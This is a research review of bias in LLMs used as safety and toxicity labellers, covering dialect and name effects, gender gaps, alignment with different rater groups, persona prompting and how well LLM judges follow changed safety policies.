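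The direction of the effects is much more consistent than their size would suggest. If each model's direction were an independent coin toss, the chance of at least 18 of 19 leaning the same way would be less than 1 in 10,000. But the models aren't independent, because their training data overlaps and they all read the same introductions with the same names. A few odd names could therefore tilt all of them together. The Arab lists, for example, include Arlene, Shari and Rajesh, which are weak cues and may have diluted the effect. The agreement between models is good evidence that these particular texts tilt LLMs in a shared direction, but a gap of 0.012 is still small.

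Dialect had a much bigger effect. The toxicity gap of 0.091 means about nine more toxic labels for every 100 messages in AAE. Törnberg doesn't report how many of the 19 toxicity gaps were statistically significant. Across the dialect experiment, 121 of 304 tests were significant. The six questions with published counts account for 81 of these, leaving 40 for toxicity and nine other questions, an average of four models per question. With only 20 pairs of messages, a test can easily miss a moderate gap, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that a model treats the dialects equally.

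### Why did minority names make people look more hireable?

All 19 models called people with Arab or Black names hireable more often than people with White names, by an average of 0.031 for Black names. Employers usually show the opposite pattern. When researchers send them matched job applications, those with minority names tend to get fewer replies. But the same models rated people who introduced themselves in African American English (AAE) as far less hireable.

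Törnberg suggests that both results come from instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests and avoid offensive answers. Anyone can check whether a model prefers "Emily" to "Lakisha" on the same application, so developers have had good reason to correct that bias and may have overcorrected. Bias against dialect is harder to check for, and the correction may not extend to it.

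This account fits the results, but the experiment doesn't test it. Testing it would require running the same pairs on models before and after instruction tuning. The account also doesn't explain why Hispanic names gained nothing, with an average gap of −0.001. If the account is right, a developer who audits a labeller only by swapping names could approve one that is harsh on AAE.

### How much of this applies to harm labels?

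Toxicity is the only standard safety label among Törnberg's questions, and the toxicity result is based on only 20 messages. The names experiment included no question about toxicity or harm. Its introductions also say almost nothing about the person, which could affect the gap in ratings between names in two ways. The gap could widen because the model has little to use except the name, or it could stay small because details such as enjoying quiet evenings give no grounds for rating anyone as aggressive. The experiment can't show whether a name makes a borderline threat look worse.

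The gap in professional tone is the largest in the table and probably the least relevant to safety. Törnberg argues that AAE follows its own consistent rules, so there is no linguistic reason to rate it lower. That is right about grammar, but professional tone is a social convention, and a model that rates "gon'" as unprofessional may be applying the convention accurately. A third version of each text in casual SAE would have helped to separate prejudice against AAE from a judgement of formality. Formality is a much weaker justification for a gap in toxicity, because informal writing isn't harmful under any ordinary safety policy.

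Each prompt in the dialect experiment contained ten texts, usually in a mix of the two dialects. A model given AAE and SAE texts together may contrast them, so the gaps could be different for a model that labels one text at a time.

Törnberg also excluded refusals and answers that didn't fit the required format. About 5% of the answers in the dialect experiment were missing, but the share was 20% to 25% for the three Gemini models, which the study attributes to refusals on questions about negative attributes. Törnberg found no sign that refusals depended on dialect. But if a labeller did refuse AAE texts more often and the developer dropped them, the classifier would be trained on fewer examples of the dialect.

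Törnberg's use of constructed AAE is another weakness. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites earlier work finding that synthetic AAE understates the effects of real dialect, so his gaps may be too small. But he added features wherever the grammar allowed, which may have made the dialect denser than most people write and the gaps too large.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used 17,479 real tweets in African American English (AAE). Gemini translated each into Standard American English (SAE) and then back into AAE, and six open-weight models labelled all three versions as positive, negative or neutral. If a model gives both AAE versions the same label, rewording alone probably doesn't explain a different label for the SAE version. Among tweets whose two AAE labels matched and whose back-translation native speakers found natural, the SAE version got a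 different label 13% to 48% of the time, depending on the model.

The two models with the highest figures often changed their labels even between two African American English (AAE) versions, so they seem to react to any rewording. The other four models' figures ranged from 13% to 21%. These figures count changes in every direction, and sentiment isn't the same as harm. The results show that dialect can change an LLM's label on real posts, but not that AAE gets the harsher label.

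### Identity matters most in ambiguous cases

We should expect identity cues to matter most for borderline texts, because a judge that gives a yes-or-no label has to apply some threshold, even if it is unstated. If the threshold is 50%, for example, a cue that raises the judge's estimate of harm from 48% to 53% flips the label, while one that raises it from 90% to 95% does not.

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a different task. They wrote 15 pairs of emergency calls in English and Mandarin and asked 11 LLMs to assign each call one of five priority levels, from no police response to the most urgent. In five pairs, one call was neutral and the other added Islamic dress or a Muslim name. In another five, one call described a suspect as a Black man and the other gave no race. In the last five, a person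 was male in one call and female in the other. The models rated every version 30 times with different opening and closing phrases. The prompt told them to judge only the incident.

Six of the calls described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation, and in these the identity cue moved the priority by an average of 0.015 levels. The average was 0.207 levels in the other nine calls, which were more ambiguous and included loitering and an abandoned bag. All 34 cases in which a model's average shifted by half a level or more came from the ambiguous calls. Guey and colleagues seem to have divided the calls into these two groups after seeing the results, so their significance test for the difference deserves little weight. But the division is simple, and it puts every call about violence in progress in the same group.

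These averages ignore direction, which did not always match the stereotype. When a man left a bag at a subway station, signs that he was Muslim raised the priority by 0.385 levels in English. When a man with a backpack stood near a monument, the same kind of cue lowered the priority by 0.233, largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered it by more than 1.5 levels. When a man followed the caller home, describing him as Black lowered the priority by 0.220 in English. Guey and colleagues suggest that overcorrection in training may be one reason, as Törnberg does for hireability, but their data can't confirm it either.

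The average effect of gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English (0.154 against 0.079), while the effect of race was about half as large (0.055 against 0.109). A developer who audits a labeller only in English could miss much of its gender bias in another language.

Assigning dispatch levels is a different task from labelling harm, but in both a model applies written categories to a short text. An audit that uses only blatant insults and threats may miss large differences in how a labeller treats borderline posts that signal different races, dialects or genders.

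### The evidence on gender is thin

Few studies have tested whether changing a man to a woman in a text changes its toxicity or harm label. Törnberg compared names only within each gender. TU Ilmenau's *New publication in Communication Methods and Measures* (2025) describes a study of more than 24,000 German comments about politicians, in which models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 caught open insults but often missed stereotyping and discrimination. Real comments about women and men differ in content, so such a study can't isolate the effect of gender.

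The closest matched test of harm labels compares women with other groups, not with men. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) uses 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a public test for hate speech detectors. Each template has seven versions, about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four LLMs from Chinese companies labelled every version. All four scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones.

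Two of the four models missed hate against women more often than the same hate against the other groups, Tencent's Hy4 by 8.3 percentage points and DeepSeek Flash by 4.4. Wang and Song also collected the models' explanations. Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Such explanations show which rule a model cited, but may not reflect how it produced the label.

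Some of these swaps change more than the group named. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a stranger, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group. A judge may have some reason to read a threat against "that woman" as personal, so the matched pair doesn't show with certainty that the judge made an error. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which can't be read as being about one person.

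Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's to 2.6, and both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The definition doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

The same study shows why groups should be compared on matched templates. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of those 13 errors were on sentences with slurs that Black people have reclaimed, and HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups. On the matched templates, the gap shrank to 3.6 points.

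Gender swaps can also test moral judgement. Si, Wang and colleagues (*Harsher on Male?*, 2026) asked ten LLMs for advice about 1,298 cases of misconduct, presenting the user as either a man or a woman. In conflicts between partners, the LLMs put full blame on the user 23 percentage points more often when the user was a man. In public conflicts, the difference was about 6 points. The partner cases also changed the victim's gender, since the man had a girlfriend and the woman had a boyfriend. Gemini 3 Pro scored the replies, so part of the gap could come from how it reacts to gendered words.

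Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 for abusing a woman and 6.10 for abusing a man. Llama 4 Scout always answered 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7. Each figure comes from up to 50 repeats of one question, so it is precise but covers only a very narrow case.

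Guey and colleagues found a similar tendency to protect women. When callers said someone was following them home, models gave women higher priority than men, and no model gave men higher priority. This is consistent with Wang and Song's findings, since an LLM could take violence against an individual woman more seriously and still be slow to recognise an insult as an attack on women as a group. However, the studies used different models, and none tested both tendencies in the same model.

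Some evidence also suggests that gendered words have little effect. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) replaced words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones and had GPT-4o score the texts again for 19 features of persuasive language. The ranking of the results barely changed, with correlations of about 0.99. However, a rank correlation would also stay high if every result had moved by the same amount, and scoring persuasive language is a different task from labelling harm. On present evidence, a developer can't assume that a labeller favours either gender and would have to test the particular model.

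### Where might the dialect gap come from?

LLMs learn most of their English from web text, and very little of it is in AAE. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of training text with an automatic dialect detector. In most of the collections, the detector classified between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as African American Language, their term for AAE. The true share may be lower. Three native speakers checked a sample from C4, a widely used web collection, and found features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts the detector rated most likely to be in it. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

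The AAE that does appear is often unrepresentative of how people use it. Of the C4 texts in which the native speakers found features of the dialect, they thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12% of the documents that the detector picked out overlapped with hip hop lyrics. The native speakers also judged that roughly a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but this figure is uncertain because they agreed with each other no more than they would by chance.

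Filtering makes the shortage worse. Developers use automatic filters to remove low-quality or toxic pages before training, and 13 of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested, including toxicity filters, were more likely to remove AAE than mainstream English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that human-labelled hate speech datasets associated AAE with toxicity and that models trained on them learned the association. A biased filter may therefore remove ordinary AAE from an LLM's training data before anyone uses that LLM to label toxicity.

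Deas and colleagues studied the training text, not the models trained on it, so the link to harsher labels remains an inference. Researchers could test it directly by training two models on collections that differ only in their African American English and comparing the toxicity gaps.

Instruction tuning could then hide part of the problem. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, compared what models inferred about speakers from texts in AAE and SAE. They call the prejudice they found covert because it appeared when dialect hinted at race but no prompt mentioned race. Training on human feedback reduced the racism that models expressed openly, but the prejudice against AAE remained. This supports Törnberg's explanation for the contrast between names and dialect, although it doesn't show that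 the same training caused the hireability advantage.

The feedback stage may also add bias. In this stage, a reward model scores an LLM's answers, and training pushes the LLM towards answers with high scores. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less often on texts in AAE, and often scored these texts below mainstream versions. An LLM trained with such scores could learn to treat AAE as worse English, though Mire and colleagues tested only the reward models, not the LLMs trained with them.

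Some features of the dialect seem to matter more than others. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* measured how strongly six models preferred to continue a tweet in SAE over an equivalent continuation in AAE. All six preferred SAE most strongly for tweets with certain sentence structures, especially negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". Words placed before the verb, such as "done" in "she done finished", also had a fairly strong effect. Habitual "be" and forms such as "we was" had weaker effects.

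This experiment measured a preference for standard grammar, but a model can prefer standard grammar without labelling nonstandard grammar toxic. Törnberg's texts combined several features, so the results don't show which ones raised the toxicity labels. Researchers could find out by adding one feature at a time to the same message. Other varieties of English share many of AAE's features, so a labeller that gives harsher labels to texts with double negatives would also penalize speakers of those varieties that use them.

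## Whose sense of harm do the labels reflect?

People disagree about what is harmful, partly along lines of race and age. LLM labels tend to match White raters' judgements of offensive text better than Black raters', but the gap is only a few percentage points when researchers compare individual ratings. There is no consistent pattern for gender. These comparisons look at different readers of the same text, whereas the matched-pair tests in the last section changed who seemed to have written it.

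### How much do people disagree?

The DICES-350 dataset contains 350 conversations in which crowdworkers discussed sensitive topics with Google's LaMDA chatbot. Another 112 people each rated all 350 for harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and polarisation. A conversation counts as unsafe for a rater if they ticked any of these.

In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) compared each person's ratings with the share of all raters who called a conversation unsafe, and found a median correlation of 0.51. When they split the raters randomly into two halves, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.95. A single rater therefore predicts the overall view much less accurately than a large group does. Some of the disagreement is related to demographics. Movva and colleagues cite earlier work on the DICES dataset in which White men were more likely than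 other raters to call a conversation safe.

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) describe POPQUORN, which covers offensive language. They recruited 262 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race, and asked them to rate 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline comments because they expected a rater's background to matter most there. Agreement among the raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29.

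Compared with White raters, Black raters scored the same comment about 0.29 points higher and Hispanic raters scored it about 0.30 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 gave scores 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults. Men and women did not differ significantly, although Pei and Jurgens note that other studies of toxic language have found a gender difference. These differences are modest on a five-point scale, but large enough to move a borderline comment across a threshold. They are also less certain than the published significance tests suggest, because each person rated about 50 comments and the regression does not account for that. A few unusual people in a small group could therefore produce a gap that appears statistically significant.

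### What does a majority label discard?

Developers usually reduce such ratings to one label by majority vote. If 57 of the 112 DICES raters call a conversation unsafe, it gets the same label as one that all 112 call unsafe. A classifier trained on these labels cannot learn that raters disagreed about the first conversation.

The vote also hides who disagreed. Suppose Black raters make up 13% of a pool and all of them find a comment harmful. The majority label will be "harmless" unless about 43% of the other raters agree with them. Recruiting a representative sample doesn't solve this, because it gives a minority group a minority of the votes. If no other raters objected, a soft label of 0.13 would preserve the share who did, but not that they included every Black rater.

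Asking experts instead does not remove the problem. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compared more than 100 crowd raters with trust and safety experts on 350 chatbot conversations. It found that the disagreements followed patterns in the structure and content of the dialogue and in the raters' reasons, which we wouldn't expect if they were only careless mistakes.

An LLM labeller normally gives one answer too, but that answer doesn't come from a vote. To find out whose judgement its labels resemble, researchers have to compare them with labels from people whose backgrounds they know.

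### Are LLM labels closer to White raters' judgements?

The best evidence on whose judgments LLM labels reflect comes from *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2023), which tested nine LLMs, including GPT-4 and several small open models. The models scored POPQUORN's Reddit comments and a set of emails that people had rated for politeness. The prompts did not mention any group. For each text, the researchers measured the distance between the LLM's score and each rater group's average score.

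The LLMs' scores for both offensiveness and politeness were closer to the average scores of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. Gender mattered less. Only one of the nine models showed a significant gender difference on offensiveness, though most were closer to women's scores on politeness.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash three prompts for each of four tasks, and checked whether each label matched each individual rater's. On the two POPQUORN tasks, the models again agreed more with White raters. But on NLPositionality, a set of 299 social media posts labelled for toxicity, they agreed more with raters who were not White. Which gender and education groups the models agreed with more also changed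 between datasets.

Brown and colleagues found small effects in both directions, with estimates from 0.46 to 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 means no difference between groups. Disagreement among people about a text predicted the LLM's agreement with them far better than any demographic trait did. Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers who label data with LLMs need not worry much about under-representing particular groups.

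Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, come out between these positions. They collected 219,359 human ratings of offensive or hateful language from five datasets and had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate the same texts. Most group differences changed direction or disappeared from one dataset to the next. GPT-4o mini's ratings, for instance, were closer to women's in four datasets and closer to men's in the fifth. Only the gap between Black and White raters kept its direction in all five:

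| Dataset | Share from Black raters | GPT-4o mini's correlation with Black raters | GPT-4o mini's correlation with White raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 34% | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 9% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 7% | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN (offensiveness) | 13% | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 4% | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Both studies include NLPositionality, but their results seem to conflict. One likely reason is that Brown and colleagues grouped all non-White raters together. GPT-4o mini's ratings of these posts correlated about as well with Asian raters' ratings (0.65) as with White raters', so combining the groups can hide the low correlation for Black raters. It could also hide differences in POPQUORN, where Black and Hispanic raters departed from White raters in opposite directions.

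The two studies also describe NLPositionality's raters differently. Brown and colleagues count 296 White raters and 766 others, which makes about 28% White, whereas Alipour and colleagues put the White share at 62%. They may have counted ratings instead of people, or left out raters who belonged to none of their four groups. The mismatch matters because NLPositionality is the only dataset in which Brown and colleagues found the racial gap reversed.

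### How can a gap appear when the groups agree?

A group can look closer to an LLM because of the texts its members happened to rate. Suppose that an LLM matches 90% of ratings on easy texts and 50% on hard ones, whoever the rater is. Two groups each supply 1,000 ratings, but Group A received mostly easy texts and Group B mostly hard ones:

| Raters | Matches on easy texts | Matches on hard texts | Overall match |
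|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 720 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 82% |
| Group B | 360 of 400 | 300 of 600 | 66% |

The LLM matches both groups' ratings equally often on texts of the same difficulty. The overall gap of 16 points arises only because the groups rated different mixes of easy and hard texts, so it is not evidence that the LLM shares Group A's sense of harm. Difficulty is a confounder because it affects how often the LLM matches a rating and differs between the groups. Such a difference could arise in practice if a project recruited one group later than the other and gave it a different batch of texts. It cannot arise in DICES, where every rater saw every conversation.

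Individual sensitivity can have a similar effect. An LLM that flags a lot of text will agree more often with people who also flag a lot. If one group of recruits happens to include several such people, the whole group will seem to share the LLM's standard.

The number of raters behind each average matters too. An average comment in POPQUORN has 8.7 ratings, of which about seven come from White raters and one from a Black rater. An average of seven ratings is much steadier than a single rating, so an LLM's scores will correlate better with it even if both groups hold the same views. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of *n* ratings, where α is the reliability of one:

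reliability = *n*α / (1 + (*n* − 1)α).

If we take POPQUORN's alpha of 0.29 as the reliability of one rating, the average of seven ratings has a reliability of about 0.74. Correlations shrink with the square root of reliability, so a correlation of 0.67 with the White average would fall to 0.67 × √(0.29 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42 with a single rater of any race, which is the table's figure for Black raters.

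The match is partly coincidental, since some comments had two or more Black raters, which would raise the expected figure to perhaps 0.47. Still, noise could explain most of the POPQUORN gap. It could also inflate the gap that Sun and colleagues found, because they measured distance from group averages and report that Black and Asian raters' averages varied more. However, Alipour and colleagues shuffled the raters' demographic labels, keeping group sizes fixed, and report that the correlations were not due to chance. But their tests of the difference between Black and White raters did not adjust for group size.

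Alipour and colleagues also analysed individual ratings, which avoid this problem. The LLM's rating exactly matched about 60% of them. From that baseline, their regression implies that the LLM matched a Black rater about 2 percentage points less often than a White rater. The gap grew to about 3 points when they controlled for the text's difficulty, the rating itself, the rater's sensitivity compared with others who rated the same text, and how closely the rater agreed with their own group.

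Difficulty had a much larger effect. The regression implies that making a text harder by two standard deviations would cut a 60% chance of a match to about 21%. The regression's pseudo-R², a measure of how well it predicts matches, rose from 0.015 with only the dataset and demographics to 0.213 with the controls added. The effect of difficulty is partly arithmetic, since an LLM that gives one label cannot match everyone when people split evenly. A racial gap could still do harm. Race is a weak predictor of whether an LLM will match any one rating, but a small gap that is always in the same direction will be present throughout a set of training labels.

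Two of the controls are open to question. If the group average includes the rater's own score, as the description suggests, a lone Black rater always agrees perfectly with their group. This could overstate agreement in small groups, and it may be why the gap grew. The control for sensitivity may remove real disagreement along with any differences that arose by chance in recruitment. If Black raters score a comment higher because they have met more abuse of that kind, their sensitivity is part of the difference in judgement that we want to measure.

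### What would settle the dispute?

DICES is suited to comparing groups because everyone rated the same conversations, but it has too few raters to show whether GPT-4 agrees with some groups more than others. Movva and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the 350 conversations and found a correlation of 0.59 with the average human rating. That was higher than the correlation for 81% of individual raters, but lower than the 0.72 for the average of three randomly chosen raters. GPT-4's correlations with ten groups, defined by race and gender, differed no more than chance could explain.

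That is not evidence of equal alignment, because the chance ranges were wide. For Latina women, the range was 0.44 to 0.64, so the test could have missed a substantial gap. Individuals also varied about as much within a group as across the whole pool, so a group average can describe its members poorly.

A better test would keep the DICES design and recruit far more raters. Narrowing a margin of 0.10 to 0.03 would take roughly eleven times as many people, or more than 1,200, each rating all the conversations. Researchers would also need to:

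- average the same number of raters from each group, and report Black, Hispanic and Asian raters separately
- give the raters and the LLM the same written policy
- ask some people to rate the same text twice, to separate real differences of view from carelessness
- report the results both with and without a control for sensitivity
- repeat the test on several kinds of text, with several LLMs.

The shared policy matters because some disagreement between LLMs and people seems to be about rules. In Movva and colleagues' study, GPT-4 called 27 conversations safe that most people called unsafe. In 17 of these, the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal question. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 took a stricter view of advice, like these raters. GPT-4 also called 21 conversations unsafe that most people called safe, usually because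 the chatbot had voiced a stereotype or had not condemned a hateful remark. These labels may reflect a developer's choices about how a chatbot should behave more than the views of any demographic group.

Even a large study of this kind would describe only the population it sampled. Nearly all the evidence here concerns English text and uses mostly American racial categories, so it shows little about differences between countries.

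### Can an LLM label as a member of a group?

If an LLM's labels fit some groups poorly, a developer could use persona prompting, which tells the model to answer as a member of a given group, and combine the results across groups. A typical prompt in Sun and colleagues' study was "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?" Naming the group brought GPT-3.5's offensiveness scores closer to those of Black raters but did not do the same for GPT-4's, and it made both models worse at predicting Black raters' politeness scores.

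Persona prompting works only if the LLM can predict how groups' ratings differ. Movva and colleagues tested this by prompting GPT-4 to predict which of two racial groups had rated a DICES conversation as more unsafe. Its predictions had almost no correlation with the real differences between White raters and Black, Asian or Latino raters.

In *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave four LLMs pairs of opposite personas, such as "Muslim" and "Not Muslim", and had them label 3,003 tweets and 998 comments from YouTube and Reddit. The labels differed between the two personas on 2% to 12% of texts, depending on the model, the persona and the dataset. Das and colleagues take this as evidence that LLMs have annotator bias. But their figures show only how often the labels differed. They describe which persona flagged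 more texts only in general terms, saying for example that GPT-4o tended to flag texts about gender or religion more often when its persona was female. They also don't report how often the labels would have changed if they had run the same prompt twice.

The wording of the prompt seems to have had a large effect of its own on accuracy. On the tweets, Llama 3.1 matched the human labels 55% of the time whether its persona was a Muslim or a non-Muslim annotator. It would have scored 69% by calling every tweet hateful. With personas that mentioned gender or disability, it scored between 76% and 81%. Mentioning Islam at all seems to have lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, while the persona's religion made almost no difference.

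Developers therefore can't use persona labels to measure a model's default bias, meaning the bias in the labels it gives when the prompt names no group. Suppose an LLM flags 24% of posts as a Black rater and 20% as a White rater. With no persona, it might flag 20%, 24% or 35%, and the 4-point gap is consistent with any of these. The gap reflects the model's associations with the two groups and the effect of adding words to the prompt. A model could also give the same labels under every persona and still be much harsher on one dialect. To measure default bias, researchers have to leave the persona out and compare the model's labels with those of real people, as Sun, Alipour and Brown and their colleagues did.

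The same limit applies to *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026). Three LLMs scored DICES-derived prompts, each with a demographic profile attached, from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). No group's average score differed from the overall average by more than 0.06. Naseem and colleagues present this as low but real sensitivity to demographics. But the instruction to judge a query "under the given demographic context" doesn't make clear whether the profile describes the person asking or the person judging.

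The researchers also collected no human ratings to show whether the shifts were right. Risk scores were higher with White and male profiles, whereas White men among the human DICES raters were more likely to choose "safe". This comparison is only suggestive, because the people judged a chatbot's replies and the LLMs judged prompts, but it gives no sign that the profiles reproduced real differences. The main measure of sensitivity is also hard to interpret, because the paper gives two values for GPT-4o, 0.119 and 0.092.

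In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) compared a model's labels with people's much more closely. They used about 136,000 hate speech labels from more than 8,000 annotators who had reported traits such as age, religion, income and political views. They then had Solar, an open model, label the same posts as if it had each annotator's traits. They tested 1,950 combinations of an annotator trait and a target of hate, for example checking whether Christian annotators label hate against bisexual people differently from other annotators.

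The people showed a significant difference in 900 combinations (46%), and the personas in only 65 (3%). In the 36 combinations where both showed a difference, the strength and direction of the personas' bias had almost no relation to the people's (correlation −0.105). Three other models gave similar results. A larger model might do better than the fairly small ones Giorgi and colleagues used, but Movva and colleagues' result for GPT-4 suggests that size alone may not be enough.

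Persona labels can also make poor training data. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 label about 4,000 conversations in which users had sometimes abused a chatbot. It labelled each conversation as eight personas, modelled on the eight experts who had labelled the original data. The personas agreed with one another far more than the experts had, with an alpha of up to 0.91 compared with 0.65.

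The researchers then trained classifiers on either set of labels and tested them on the experts' labels. Depending on the type of classifier, those trained on human labels scored an F1 of 85.8 to 88.6, and those trained on persona labels scored 83.1 to 84.5. The two types that learned a separate profile for each annotator lost the most, 4.4 and 5.1 points. This makes sense if the personas had failed to capture how individual experts differed. (A second dataset, of tweets about Brexit, is less useful, because the prompt asked about hate "towards Brexit" instead of hate towards people.)

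Sarumi and colleagues did not train a classifier on labels that Llama 2 produced without a persona, so some or all of the loss may have come from using Llama 2 as the labeller rather than from the personas.

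## Can an LLM labeller apply the rules of another language or culture?

LLM labellers can only partly apply the rules of another language or culture. They can use an explanation of an unfamiliar word, but they tend to apply the standard of harm they learned in training, even when the written policy sets a different one. In the few languages where researchers have compared LLM labels with people's, agreement ranges from poor to fairly good.

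A labeller can mislabel a text from another culture by misreading it, or by understanding it but applying the wrong standard. In Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore, "ceca" is a slur for Indian nationals. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) traces it to a trade agreement between Singapore and India, and a labeller that takes the word to mean the agreement will misread comments that use the slur. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) gives the example of "Is it OK to eat frog meat?" The question is easy to understand, but a cheerful yes would conflict with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies. A glossary in the prompt can correct a misreading, but correcting a wrong standard requires a different policy and a labeller that follows it.

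It isn't always clear which failure has occurred. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) reports that Western LLMs flagged comments about disability that disabled people in India did not find harmful, and missed ableist expressions specific to Indian culture. The missed expressions look like misreadings, but the false alarms could be either failure.

### Measuring the two failures separately

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges for both problems. Ten were general LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were models trained for safety classification, including Llama Guard 4. The paper treats a ruling as two steps. The judge first identifies the category of harm a prompt touches on, if any, and how severe it is. It then applies the policy, which states which categories and severities count as unsafe. For example, a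 neutral remark about the history of discrimination against women falls under "violence and hate" but has low severity, so the paper's standard policy treats it as safe.

Most of the results come from two sets of prompts. One has 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and about half of these prompts require local knowledge. The other has 194 English prompts that use slang or mention events from after July 2024, close to the end of many judges' training data. Human annotators recorded the category and severity of every prompt, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under a new policy without asking people to label the prompts again.

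Context-sensitivity is the share of verdicts that change when the judge also sees an explanation of an unfamiliar term:

context-sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*f*(*x* + *c*, *s*) ≠ *f*(*x*, *s*)].

Here *f* is the judge's verdict, *x* a prompt, *c* the explanation and *s* the safety policy. The bracket counts as 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match, and the sum runs over all *N* prompts. Steerability leaves the prompt alone and replaces the policy *s* with a new one, *s*′:

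steerability = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*f*(*x*, *s*′) ≠ *f*(*x*, *s*)].

Neither measure records whether a change was correct. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would score about 50% on both, so the researchers also compared the verdicts with the human labels.

### Explanations help with new words

On the English prompts with new slang and events, explanations raised the judges' average F1 by about 0.06 and brought some weaker models close to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. On the French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese prompts, explanations did not consistently help. Alloula and colleagues think this is because most judges already knew the local terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm on either set of prompts.

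Judges changed their verdicts more often on prompts with words that are rare in web text. This is sensible, but a familiar word can also take on a new meaning. For example, one prompt used "LeBron" as a euphemism for masturbation, and explaining this meaning changed the verdict only 38% of the time.

These results are encouraging for anyone who labels text in a fast-changing dialect, but the task was easier than it would be in practice because people had written an explanation for each difficult term. A developer with 100,000 unlabelled posts would first have to work out which terms need explaining, and the labeller may give no sign when it misinterprets one.

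### What happens when the policy changes?

Removing the safety policy from the prompt changed the judges' accuracy by no more than 0.02, because the standard they had learned in training was already close to the policy. Alloula and colleagues call this learned standard the judge's prior. A good score under a conventional policy is therefore no evidence that the judge followed it.

The researchers then tried two policies that conflict with this prior. One treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other was stricter than the standard policy and treated even neutral information about a harmful subject as unsafe, including a question about where to find help with self-harm. On the prompts in four languages, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. Even if every change was correct, at least about 78 verdicts in a set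 of 779 still followed the standard policy.

To test whether the judges simply couldn't follow unusual instructions, the researchers gave them an absurd policy under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most judges applied it with more than 95% accuracy to texts about sport and other harmless subjects. Most also applied it correctly to the multilingual prompts, which don't mention sport and so should all have counted as safe, but the Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of these verdicts wrong. These judges could apply a strange rule as long as the text contained nothing their training had taught them to flag.

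The words "safe" and "unsafe" also seem to lead judges to apply the standard they learned. Alloula and colleagues rewrote the task so that judges sorted prompts into categories 1 and 2, with the same definitions but no mention of safety. Steerability more than doubled under the two altered policies.

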